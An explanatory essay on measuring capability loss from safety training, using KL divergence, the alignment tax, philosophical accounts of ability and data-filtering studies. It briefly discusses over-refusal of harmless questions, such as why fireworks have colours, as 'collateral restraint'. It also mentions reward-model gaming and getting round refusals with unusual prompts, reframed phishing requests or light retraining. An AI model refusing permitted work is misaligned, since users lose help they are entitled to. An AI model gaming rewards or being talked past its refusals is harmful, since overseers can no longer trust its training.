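# What Counts as Capability Loss When Safety Training Changes a Language Model's Outputs

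## How training after pretraining changes what a model says

A large language model is a computer program that takes text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. The result is called a base model. Post-training is all the later training, which turns the base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Safety training is the part of post-training in which developers try to make some outputs rarer or change how the model handles risky requests.

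Since 2021, researchers have reported that models sometimes score lower on standard tests after the training that follows pretraining, and they call this drop an alignment tax. It is harder to tell when a drop is a loss of ability, because the training was meant to change the model's outputs. For example, few people would say a model was damaged because it no longer gives instructions for making a bomb.

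### A model as a distribution over replies

A language model generates a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. The probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt make up the model's output distribution for that prompt.

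Suppose a language model has only four possible replies to the prompt "Suggest a name for a grey cat". It gives Smokey a probability of 50%, Ash 25%, and Misty and Pebble 12.5% each. The software then picks a reply at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If the prompt is sent a hundred times, about fifty of the replies will be Smokey. A user who asks once and gets Smokey has learned almost nothing about whether the model would ever suggest Pebble.

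Whoever runs the model can also sharpen or flatten the distribution during sampling by changing a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. (Real systems do this for each token, and this example treats each name as one token.) Smokey rises to 73% at T = 0.5 and falls to 37% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely name approaches 100%. Changing T doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, but test results depend on it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, ran their programming tests at T = 0.6 and noted that this was not the best choice for getting a single attempt right.

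Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over all replies y, and using natural logarithms gives entropy in nats. The cat distribution has an entropy of 1.21 nats. Four equally likely names would give 1.39 nats, and a model that always produced Smokey would have an entropy of zero. Low entropy is not a fault in itself, since a good model asked for the capital of France should assign nearly all the probability to Paris.

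### What each stage of post-training rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models continue the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with executive orders, a gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fully post-trained model built on it, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both continuations contain the right answer, but post-training changed the probability of the text around it.

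Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The model trains on prompts paired with good replies, and each update raises the probability of the tokens in those replies. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different, so this stage trains the model to imitate the replies. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts with replies written by contractors for this stage of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

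Preference training uses comparisons between replies. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to score each reply. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a person would prefer the first reply, so a reply that scores 1 point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then samples new replies from the language model, scores them and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It rewards whatever the raters like, including tone, length and layout as well as substance. Direct preference optimisation, which needs less compute, drops the reward model and adjusts the language model's probabilities directly from pairs of better and worse replies.

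In a newer kind of reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's output by checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests. This stage therefore rewards success at the task, regardless of how pleasing the answer is. Developers working on reasoning and agents often skip the preference stage and go straight to this one, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

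The number and order of stages now vary widely. Lambert describes some recipes from 2026 in which developers train several specialist copies of a model, more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and then train one final model to reproduce what the specialists do. A study that compares a base model with a finished one measures the combined effect of all these stages, of which safety training is only one part.

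### KL divergence and the training objective

The standard measure of how far training has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write a for the base model's distribution and p for the trained model's. Then

KL(p‖a) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / a(y) )

The KL divergence of the trained model from the original is the average, over replies the trained model produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model makes each reply than the original does. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability and positive otherwise.

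KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose training leaves a model that always answers Smokey. KL(p‖a) is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, but KL(a‖p) is infinite because the base model gives some probability to names that the trained model never produces. Reinforcement learning usually uses KL(p‖a), which can stay small even when the trained model no longer gives some of the base model's replies.

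It enters the training objective as a penalty. The developer looks for the distribution p that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(p‖a)

where the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the starting point. The penalty is there because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a language model free to chase its scores will find text that scores well without being good.

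This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

p\*(y) = a(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward of reply y and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it in turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(p‖p\*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is at its best when p equals p\*. The ideal result of training is therefore the base distribution with each reply weighted up according to its reward. Two replies with equal rewards keep the ratio they had before, and a reply to which the base model gave zero probability stays at zero. Real training only approximates this.

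Return to the cat, and let the reward be 1 for Smokey and 0 for the other names.

| | Base model, T = 1 | Base model, T = 0.5 | Base model, T = 2 | Ideal training, β = 1 | Ideal training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokey | 50% | 72.7% | 36.9% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| Ash | 25% | 18.2% | 26.1% | 13.4% | 0.3% |
| Misty | 12.5% | 4.5% | 18.5% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| Pebble | 12.5% | 4.5% | 18.5% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
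| Entropy (nats) | 1.21 | 0.82 | 1.34 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

A reward gap of 1 means that raters favour Smokey over each rival about 73% of the time. Training with a small β turns that mild preference into a near-certain answer of Smokey. This concentration on one answer when many would be acceptable is called mode collapse. The table also shows that lowering the temperature and training on a reward can give Smokey much the same share but affect the other answers differently. Halving the temperature changes the ratio of Ash to Misty from 2:1 to 4:1, while the reward leaves it unchanged. A user with access to the temperature can quickly reset it, but the effect of the reward is stored in the model's weights.

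The penalty often measures distance from a later version of the model than the base model. Ouyang and colleagues measured it from the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty did not apply to changes made during that stage.

Distance from the starting model has some connection with lost skills. Lambert reports an experiment in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal taught models new tasks and measured how much worse they became at old ones. The drop closely followed the KL divergence between the initial and trained models (R² = 0.96), even though the divergence was measured only on prompts from the new task. The kind of training also matters. In a street-navigation study by Chu and colleagues, models trained with compass directions were tested with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. Neither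 study concerns safety training, where some of the movement away from the old distribution is the goal, whereas in teaching a new task it is mostly a side effect.

### Three deliberate changes

Askell and colleagues proposed that an AI system should be helpful, honest and harmless. Their notes on those words include three changes that make useful test cases. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

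The first is declining a dangerous request. Asked how to build a bomb, a base model might give instructions in some samples and produce forum chatter in others. After safety training, the model assigns nearly all the probability to polite refusals, so other replies become rare, as its developers intended.

Given "The nurse said that", a base model might continue with "she" nine times as often as with "he". A developer who wants to remove this gender stereotype can make the two equally likely without eliminating either, though the original proportions may well have matched the training text better.

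The third change is hedging uncertain claims. Suppose a base model is asked when a village built its bridge. It assigns a 40% probability to 1887, spreads the rest over other years, and states whichever year it samples as fact. After training, it answers "possibly 1887, but I am not sure". Askell and colleagues wanted stated confidence to match accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time.

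Post-training does not reliably deliver these changes. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with the base GPT-3 and found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Hedging improved more. When the prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to be truthful and uninformative, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently. On refusals, the team told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, and left the harder design decisions to later work. InstructGPT is therefore weak evidence about how much capability a model loses through refusal training, although its test results are among the original examples of the alignment tax.

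### From a cost of safety to a difference in scores

The phrase *alignment tax* is older than those results. Wiktionary's entry traces it to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. That October, Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), defined it as the "extra technical cost for safety". At that point the term referred to extra work, and nobody was measuring it by test scores.

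In 2021, Askell and colleagues tested the worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. Their main comparison was between the same model with and without a long prompt of fourteen exemplary conversations. With the prompt, the smaller models wrote worse Python code and the two largest wrote better code. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size, but changes in formatting affected scores much more.

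In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied the term "alignment tax" to drops in performance after retraining. Their RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings to short texts, and translating from French. Mixing pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning removed much of the loss without making raters like the replies any less.

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) then separated this performance tax from the expense of developing an aligned model and from the delay in releasing it. A capability has a performance tax if the aligned model performs below the unaligned model's level, Z. Leike thought benchmarks were a clumsy way to measure the tax and suggested counting the extra computation the aligned model needs to reach Z. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one to reach Z, the tax is 100%. The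 tax is negative when the aligned model does better than the unaligned one.

By 2026 the benchmark version had become a formula. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as

Δ = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

where Φ is a model's score on a set of general tests, taken before and after safety training. The appeal is obvious, since anyone with two models and a test can compute it. But the result is a measure of lost ability only if the model before training is the right standard and the score measures ability.

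The choice of starting model is less settled than the formula implies. Sun and colleagues define "before" as the pretrained model, but their experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone post-training. Starting from these models isolates the effect of the added safety stage better than starting from a base model would, but it doesn't measure the full change from the pretrained model. Using a base model also creates problems. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter base GPT-3, but a base model that rambles instead of answering a question may still be able to answer it. For the nurse prompt, using the base model as the standard means treating a ratio of nine "she" to one "he" as correct.

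Researchers also disagree about whether post-training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. *LIMA*, a study of fine-tuning on very few examples, argued that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use. Lambert accepts something close to this for light post-training but rejects it for the long reinforcement-learning runs behind current reasoning models, which raise scores across many kinds of problem. If Lambert is right, a finished model can have lost one ability and gained several others, and a single average score will hide the loss.

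Scores can overstate a loss, as the bridge example shows. Over many such questions, a base model that states a year flatly might be right 40% of the time. If the model hedges every answer after further training, as in "possibly 1887, but I am not sure", and a strict grader gives hedged answers no marks, the measured loss is 40 points, although the year is still in the reply. Sun and colleagues list the calibration of refusals and the sensitivity of benchmarks among the possible sources of an apparent tax. Noise is another problem when comparing scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of the evaluation literature, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

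Young's *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026) tries to avoid relying on before-and-after scores. It treats safety and each capability as directions in the space of a model's internal activations, and defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the capability directions span. At a rate of 0, safety can improve without reducing capability, and at 1 the two cannot change independently. The theory assumes that models encode safety and capabilities as straight lines, and Young offers its fit with earlier experiments as illustration, not evidence. Young takes each capability direction to be the one in which a chosen metric for that capability rises fastest from the base model, so the definition still depends on a starting model and a score.

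## What it means for a model to have a capability and to lose it

Suppose a model answers 72% of a set of chemistry questions correctly before safety training and 36% afterwards. Training may have damaged what the model learned about chemistry, or the model may just decline more questions. To tell which, we need to define what a model can do separately from what it did on the test. Philosophers have long argued over how to make this distinction for people.

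### Success when the model tries

The idea that a person can do something if they would succeed on trying goes back to David Hume, according to *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2023). Someone sitting on a sofa can swim, because they would swim if they got into the water and tried. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this conditional analysis to language models. On their account, a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. The conditions include the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the rest of the setup around the model's weights. To make X testable, an evaluator also chooses a set of questions and a rule for what counts as success.

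Each part of the definition rules out a mistake. A program that picks every token at random will sometimes produce a correct proof, but it does not do so reliably. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries keeps that ability in a dark room, so failure under one set of conditions is weak evidence that an ability is missing. And if a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is a coincidence and does not show that the model can add.

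A language model may not try to do anything in the human sense, and Harding and Sharadin's account does not require it to. They count an output as an attempt at X when the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at X. They test this by changing the input. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rephrasing the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model that was told to output 57 fails because it still outputs 57 when the sum is 58. A model that gives 67 for both phrasings, and 68 when 23 becomes 24, passes and counts as trying to add, even though its answers are wrong.

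The evaluator then runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and checks how often the rest succeed. Harding and Sharadin accept that such tests cannot settle every case. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input should change the output, so the evaluator has nothing to hold constant. They therefore also allow evidence from the model's internal computations.

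This procedure separates the two explanations of the chemistry scores. Suppose the model attempted 900 of 1,000 questions before safety training and got 720 right. Afterwards it attempted 450 and got 360 right. The score halved, but the model was right on 80% of its attempts both times:

score = share of questions attempted × success rate on attempts

Harding and Sharadin think RLHF usually makes a model less likely to try harmful tasks without changing, for most tasks, how often it succeeds when it tries. They point out that RLHF changes the weights much less than pretraining does, that it penalises large shifts in the output distribution, and that unusual prompts or light retraining can get around it. These reasons apply better to the RLHF of 2022 than to today's long reinforcement-learning runs.

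An unchanged success rate on attempted questions can also hide a capability loss. If the model now declines the hardest questions, the 450 it still attempts are the easier ones. It might have answered 95% of those correctly before training, in which case 80% is a real drop. The comparison has to use only questions that the model attempted both before and after training.

### When something blocks the attempt

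The conditional analysis has well-known counterexamples. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, distinguish masked abilities from averted attempts. A drunk gymnast who tries a handstand and falls has a masked ability, because she still has the skill but drunkenness interferes with it. Content filters interfere in much the same way when they delete a model's harmful replies before the user sees them. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability, although the product as a whole lacks it.

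Cases in which someone cannot even try are harder to explain. Betty is in a coma and cannot raise her arm, yet she would succeed if she tried, because she could only try if she were awake. Someone with a severe phobia may likewise be unable even to try to touch a spider. On the conditional analysis, both have abilities they seem to lack.

A model trained to decline is more like the person with the phobia than the drunk gymnast. Harding and Sharadin imagine RLHF that works perfectly, so no prompt gets the model to try to produce hate speech. They admit that training would then seem to have removed the ability, even if the model would still succeed if it tried. Their evaluation procedure can't settle the case, because it would discard every output.

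Mandelkern and colleagues developed one repair in 2017. On their account, a person can do X as long as some action, which need not be X itself, is "practically available" to them and trying it would result in X. A dart player who sees left and right reversed can hit the left side of the board by aiming at the right. Similarly, a model might refuse to write a phishing email but produce one when asked for an example to use in staff training. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is to a model by the total probability of the outputs that would carry it out.

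In *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, Kittle (2023) argues that repairs of this kind are circular. If trying to do something is just acting, then asking whether a person can try repeats the original question. Probabilities avoid this circularity because an evaluator can estimate them without first deciding what the model can do. But defining availability by probability brings back the confusion that the definition was meant to remove, because a model's ability would then shrink whenever refusals became more likely. The ability would also have no natural point at which it disappears, since the ideal result of RLHF never reduces a possible reply's probability to zero.

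The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin, whose view Vetter and Jaster discuss, notes that a coma might destroy the mechanism that raises Betty's arm or only prevent it from starting. In the second case, people can reasonably say either that she is able to raise her arm or that she isn't, depending on what they want to know. Vetter and Jaster reply that in one important sense an ability includes being able to start the action. Both senses are useful for a safety-trained model, because people may want to know whether training damaged the mechanism or whether the public can still start it with any prompt.

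A model might fail with every prompt anyone has tried and succeed after an hour of retraining, so a claim about capability should say under what conditions the model can do the task. Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained model as a different model, so they count its success only as indirect evidence about the original.

### Capability, propensity and reliability

A propensity is how often a model does something in ordinary use. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show mathematically how it differs from a capability. They start from item response theory, a statistical method for analysing exams. The probability that a model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b is

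P = σ(s(θ − b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and s sets how steep the rise is. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%, and more ability always helps. When θ is a propensity instead, a task has a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P = A × σ(s(θ − l)) × σ(s(u − θ))

The constant A sets the highest point to 1. Success is now less likely when the model has either too little or too much of the tendency. If u is infinite, no amount is too much, and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

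Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best on average. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, so both choose badly even if they can do the arithmetic.

Across six model families, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted performance better from models' tendencies and capabilities together than from either alone. One of the four tendencies they studied runs from prudently holding back to answering questions beyond what the model knows. Safety training that makes a model too prudent would lower its score on harmless questions without affecting its knowledge. However, the researchers deliberately shifted the tendencies in each direction and did not measure how far actual safety training shifts them.

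A model can have a capability without using it reliably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. Suppose two models both score 50% overall. One always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others, so its consistency is 1. The other solves every task on half of its runs, so its consistency is 0. The first model lacks some capabilities altogether, while the second can do every task on the test, but not reliably. Consistency does not measure ability, since a model that always fails also scores 1.

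In tests of 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They compared finished models and did not isolate the effect of safety training. If safety training lowered a model's success rate on each question from 95% to 60%, the loss would matter a lot to someone who needs a right answer the first time, but little to someone who can check the answers and ask again.

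### Restraint, removal and loss

Safety training can have four outcomes for any one ability, depending on whether the model keeps it and whether the developers wanted the change.

| | The model keeps the ability | The model loses the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers wanted the change | **Intended restraint:** it could explain how to build a bomb but declines | **Intended removal:** it lacks hazardous knowledge that developers took out on purpose |
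| Developers did not want the change | **Collateral restraint:** it declines to explain what gives fireworks their colours | **Collateral loss:** it attempts ordinary chemistry questions and gets more of them wrong |

Collateral restraint can be a serious nuisance, but only collateral loss is an unwanted drop in capability. An alignment tax computed from benchmark scores can include all four, and one round of training may produce several at once.

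Most refusal training aims to restrain a model's use of a capability rather than remove the capability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) lists other methods for developers who want to remove it. Unlearning tries to remove a capability from a model after pretraining. Data filtering removes the relevant text before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. A third method concentrates the hazardous knowledge in a small part of the network during training. Developers can then cut that part out of the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users.

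Data filtering happens before post-training, so it is not safety training in the strict sense, and a filtered model doesn't lose anything it once had. The loss is relative to an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Evo 2, a biological model whose developers excluded some viral genomes from its training data, has no such counterpart, so nobody knows how well it would have done without the filtering.

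In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They wanted openly released models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. On tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology, the filtered models showed no apparent net decline.

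O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately. They left virology and medical genomics out of both groups of subjects because these overlapped with the material they wanted to remove. Their measures of general ability would therefore miss a loss of harmless knowledge about viruses, where collateral loss seems most likely.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep a model from learning medicine, but not biology, by filtering its training data. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities. In multiple-choice tests, their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, showed no noticeable decline in biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. But filtering made smaller models worse at predicting the text of biology papers. This decline was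 smaller when the filter removed individual tokens than when it removed whole documents. Filtering can apparently remove a capability and leave general ability almost intact, at least in small models, but it may weaken closely related subjects.

### Hard cases

A model that describes a medicine's side effects only when the request is written as an exam question still has the capability to describe them, provided that the prompt does not contain the answer and that naming a different medicine changes the reply appropriately. Kittle gives a similar example: Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to heavy metal. Since the request about side effects is harmless, the model's failure to answer it in other formats is collateral restraint. A patient who never thinks of the exam format gets no benefit from the capability, which is why Harding and Sharadin distinguish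 what a model can do in general from what it can do in a particular product.

Base models need the same allowance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of testing whether a model can follow a character's mistaken belief. A base model may be unable to reply in the required format but still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models by testing each under its own best conditions. If a study gives a base model and its safety-trained successor the same chat-style prompts, the base model may look weaker than it is, and the study will then underestimate any loss.

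A model might solve a programming problem only once in a thousand attempts. Philosophers disagree about whether a lucky success shows ability. Mandelkern quotes Anthony Kenny, who guessed at the spelling of "seize", got it right half the time and denied being able to spell it. Mandelkern disagrees with Kenny and holds that a person who tries and succeeds was able to do so on that occasion, however lucky the success. A low success rate also doesn't settle whether someone has a general ability. Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt was able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he almost always failed when he tried.

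*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on a model's probability of succeeding at a task. The task counts as impossible for the model below a tiny value ε, and the model has the capability above a higher value δ. A success rate of one in a thousand would normally fall between the two. The choice of δ depends on the use. At that rate, a programmer who can check solutions automatically could run the model 3,000 times and have about a 95% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. For harmful abilities such as producing hate speech, Harding and Sharadin note that a single success may be cause for concern.

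A success rate of 1 in 1,000 doesn't by itself show what safety training did. The model might decline 999 times and solve the problem the one time it tries, which would suggest restraint. If it tries every time and fails 999 times, it is bad at the problem, but training caused a loss only if the model did better before training.

The last case is a model that can no longer imitate a cruel speaker in fiction. It doesn't refuse to write villains, but every villain it writes soon becomes considerate. If the developers only wanted to stop the model from being cruel to its users, this change is an unintended side effect. If they were building a children's storytelling product, they might have wanted it.

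It is harder to say whether the model has lost the ability. An evaluator could test this by changing what the victim is ashamed of. If the villain's insults change to match but remain feeble, the model is attempting the portrait and failing. If the villain gives the same mild speech in every version, the output is not an attempt in Harding and Sharadin's sense, and the model is showing restraint even though it has not openly refused.

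Harding and Sharadin doubt that any fixed test can measure abilities that depend on taste, such as writing beautiful poetry, so people would have to judge the results. Vetter and Jaster add that creative abilities may not depend on trying, since an artist can try and fail for years and then have the idea in the shower. An evaluator should therefore also use prompts that don't ask for cruelty, such as the opening of a chapter in which a cruel character is about to speak. If the model wrote convincing villains before training but fails with all of these prompts afterward, that is good evidence of a loss.

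## How much change a safety requirement makes necessary

Testing abilities one at a time can show which of them survived training, but not how much change to expect when training works exactly as the developers intended. Suppose a base model gives a harmful reply in half of its samples. Any model that never gives that reply has a different output distribution, however carefully its developers trained it. We can use KL divergence to calculate the smallest change that would satisfy the developers and how much further a trained model has moved.

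### The smallest change that satisfies a rule

Take a single prompt and a rule that divides the possible replies into permitted and forbidden ones. Let b(y) be 1 if the rule permits reply y and 0 if it forbids it. The base model's total probability of giving a permitted reply is then

Z = Σ a(y) b(y)

Now delete the forbidden replies from the base distribution and rescale the rest so that they sum to one. This gives the filtered base distribution:

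g(y) = a(y) b(y) / Z

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proposes g as the ideal for a model that must always obey a rule, because g preserves the base model's odds between any two permitted replies. In the paper's example, the base model is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first grown in South America than in Africa. If the rule permits both sentences, the ratio under g is still 100 to 1. But g preserves the base model's mistakes in the same way, so it is only one possible standard.

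Let p be any distribution that obeys the rule, meaning that it gives every forbidden reply a probability of zero. For each reply that p can produce, b(y) = 1, and so a(y) = Z × g(y). Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(p‖a) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / (Z g(y)) )

= −log Z + KL(p‖g)

The term −log Z comes out of the sum because it is the same for every reply and the probabilities in p add up to one. This term is the required change. It depends only on the base model and the rule, so no training method can reduce it. KL(p‖g) is the excess change, which is zero if p equals g and positive otherwise, so g is the closest distribution to the base model that obeys the rule.

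The required change is small when the base model rarely breaks the rule. It is 0.01 nats if 1% of the model's replies are forbidden, and 4.61 nats if 99% are.

Suppose someone asks a base model what happens when bleach and ammonia mix. About 50% of the time, it gives reply A, a harmful explanation of how to produce as much toxic gas as possible. Otherwise, it warns the user never to mix them (reply B), gives first aid instructions for someone who already has (reply C), or refuses to answer (reply D). The 50% figure is invented.

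| | Base model | Filtered base distribution | Always B | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reply B | 30% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Reply C | 15% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal | 5% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| KL from base (nats) | 0 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Required change | – | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Excess change | – | 0 | 0.51 | 2.30 |

All three altered models satisfy the rule, which required each to change by at least 0.69 nats. Always refusing requires a much larger change than always answering B because the base model rarely refused.

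Whether the 2.30 nats of excess are damage depends on what the developers wanted. If they wanted to stop only the harmful reply, the excess is damage, because the model has also stopped giving a useful warning and useful first aid. But if they wanted the model to refuse every question about toxic gases, refusal is the only permitted reply, so Z is 0.05 and the required change is 3.00 nats. The model that always refuses then has no excess, even though its outputs are the same. The calculation therefore can't be used to judge whether a policy of refusal is wise, because it measures only the change beyond what the policy requires.

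### Harmless prompts and long replies

On most prompts, every reply the base model is likely to give is permitted, so Z is 1, the required change is zero, and any change is excess. If the base model names a grey cat Smokey half the time and the trained model always does, the KL divergence is 0.69 nats, all of it excess. Removing the harmful reply about bleach and keeping the other replies in proportion gives the same divergence, but the safety rule requires all of that change.

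Averages over many prompts can hide this. Suppose 10 prompts in 1,000 are like the bleach question and the rest are harmless. The average required change is 0.007 nats per prompt. If training moves the model by 0.1 nats on each harmless prompt, more than 90% of the average change is excess.

An evaluator can estimate both the required change and the excess. They estimate Z as the fraction of replies sampled from the base model that are permitted. They then sample replies from the trained model and average log(p/a) to estimate the total change. Subtracting the required change from this total gives the excess. Because the total covers whole replies, small differences per token add up. A trained model that differs from its base by an average of 0.01 nats per token is 3 nats away after 300 tokens, which is as far as the model that always refuses. Much of the excess on long replies may come from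 changes in tone and layout unrelated to safety.

The required change also depends on the starting model. If a model already refuses or answers safely 95% of the time when a new round of safety training begins, that round requires a change of only 0.05 nats. The post-trained models that Sun and colleagues started from therefore probably have a smaller required change than their base models.

### Requirements about proportions

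A rule that sorts replies into permitted and forbidden can't express every safety requirement, such as balancing "she" and "he" after "The nurse said that". Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, extended the method to requirements of this kind. They describe a requirement by a feature φ(y) of each reply and the average value that the feature should have. For example, every text might have to be about sport while half of the texts mention a female character. Among all the distributions that satisfy such requirements, the closest to the base model generally has the form

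p(y) ∝ a(y) × exp( λ φ(y) )

with one λ for each feature, chosen so that the averages come out right. Absolute requirements, such as every text being about sport, correspond to letting λ grow without limit, and if all the requirements are absolute, the answer is g again. The division into required and excess change still holds: the divergence from the base model of any distribution that satisfies the requirements equals its divergence from this closest one plus the closest one's divergence from the base model.

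When there is one yes-or-no feature, the required change has a simple formula, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives. If the base model's replies have the feature with probability Z and the developer wants the probability to be μ, the required change is

μ log( μ / Z ) + (1 − μ) log( (1 − μ) / (1 − Z) )

In the nurse example, the feature is "he", Z is 0.1 and μ is 0.5, so the required change is 0.51 nats. A model that balances the pronouns but also makes every nurse complain about being tired would change by more than 0.51 nats, and the additional change from the complaints would be excess.

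The formula also covers safety rules that a model may occasionally break. For the bleach question, where half of the base model's replies are permitted, the required change grows as follows:

| Share of replies that must be permitted | Required change (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.64 |
| 99.9% | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

Raising compliance from 99% to 100% adds only about 0.06 nats to the necessary change. If a model has moved 3 nats on this question, the strictness of the rule can't explain it.

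Real models need this version because ordinary fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero. Even a tiny chance of a forbidden reply makes KL(p‖g) infinite, since g gives that reply zero probability. This version instead calculates the required change for the share of permitted replies that the model actually achieves. The rest of the divergence comes from how the model distributes probability among the permitted replies and among the forbidden ones. Suppose a model refuses the bleach question 99% of the time and gives the harmful reply 1% of the time. It has moved 2.92 nats, of which 0.64 were required and 2.28 are excess. The 1% chance of a harmful reply makes little difference to the result.

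### Why training cannot always reach the filtered distribution

Although g is well behaved, Kim and colleagues proved that no efficient model that writes one token at a time can match it in general, assuming P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP is the unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

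The proof uses a logic puzzle called 3SAT. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true". It is quick to check whether a given set of values meets every condition, but if P ≠ NP, no quick method can tell for every puzzle whether such values exist.

Suppose a base model writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and can produce every such pair, right or wrong. The rule permits only pairs in which the solution works, which a program can check quickly. A puzzle therefore has a positive probability of appearing under g exactly when it has a solution.

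If an efficient token-by-token model matched g exactly, we could multiply the probabilities it assigns to a puzzle's tokens, and the product would be positive if and only if the puzzle had a solution. This would be a quick way to decide every 3SAT puzzle, which contradicts the assumption.

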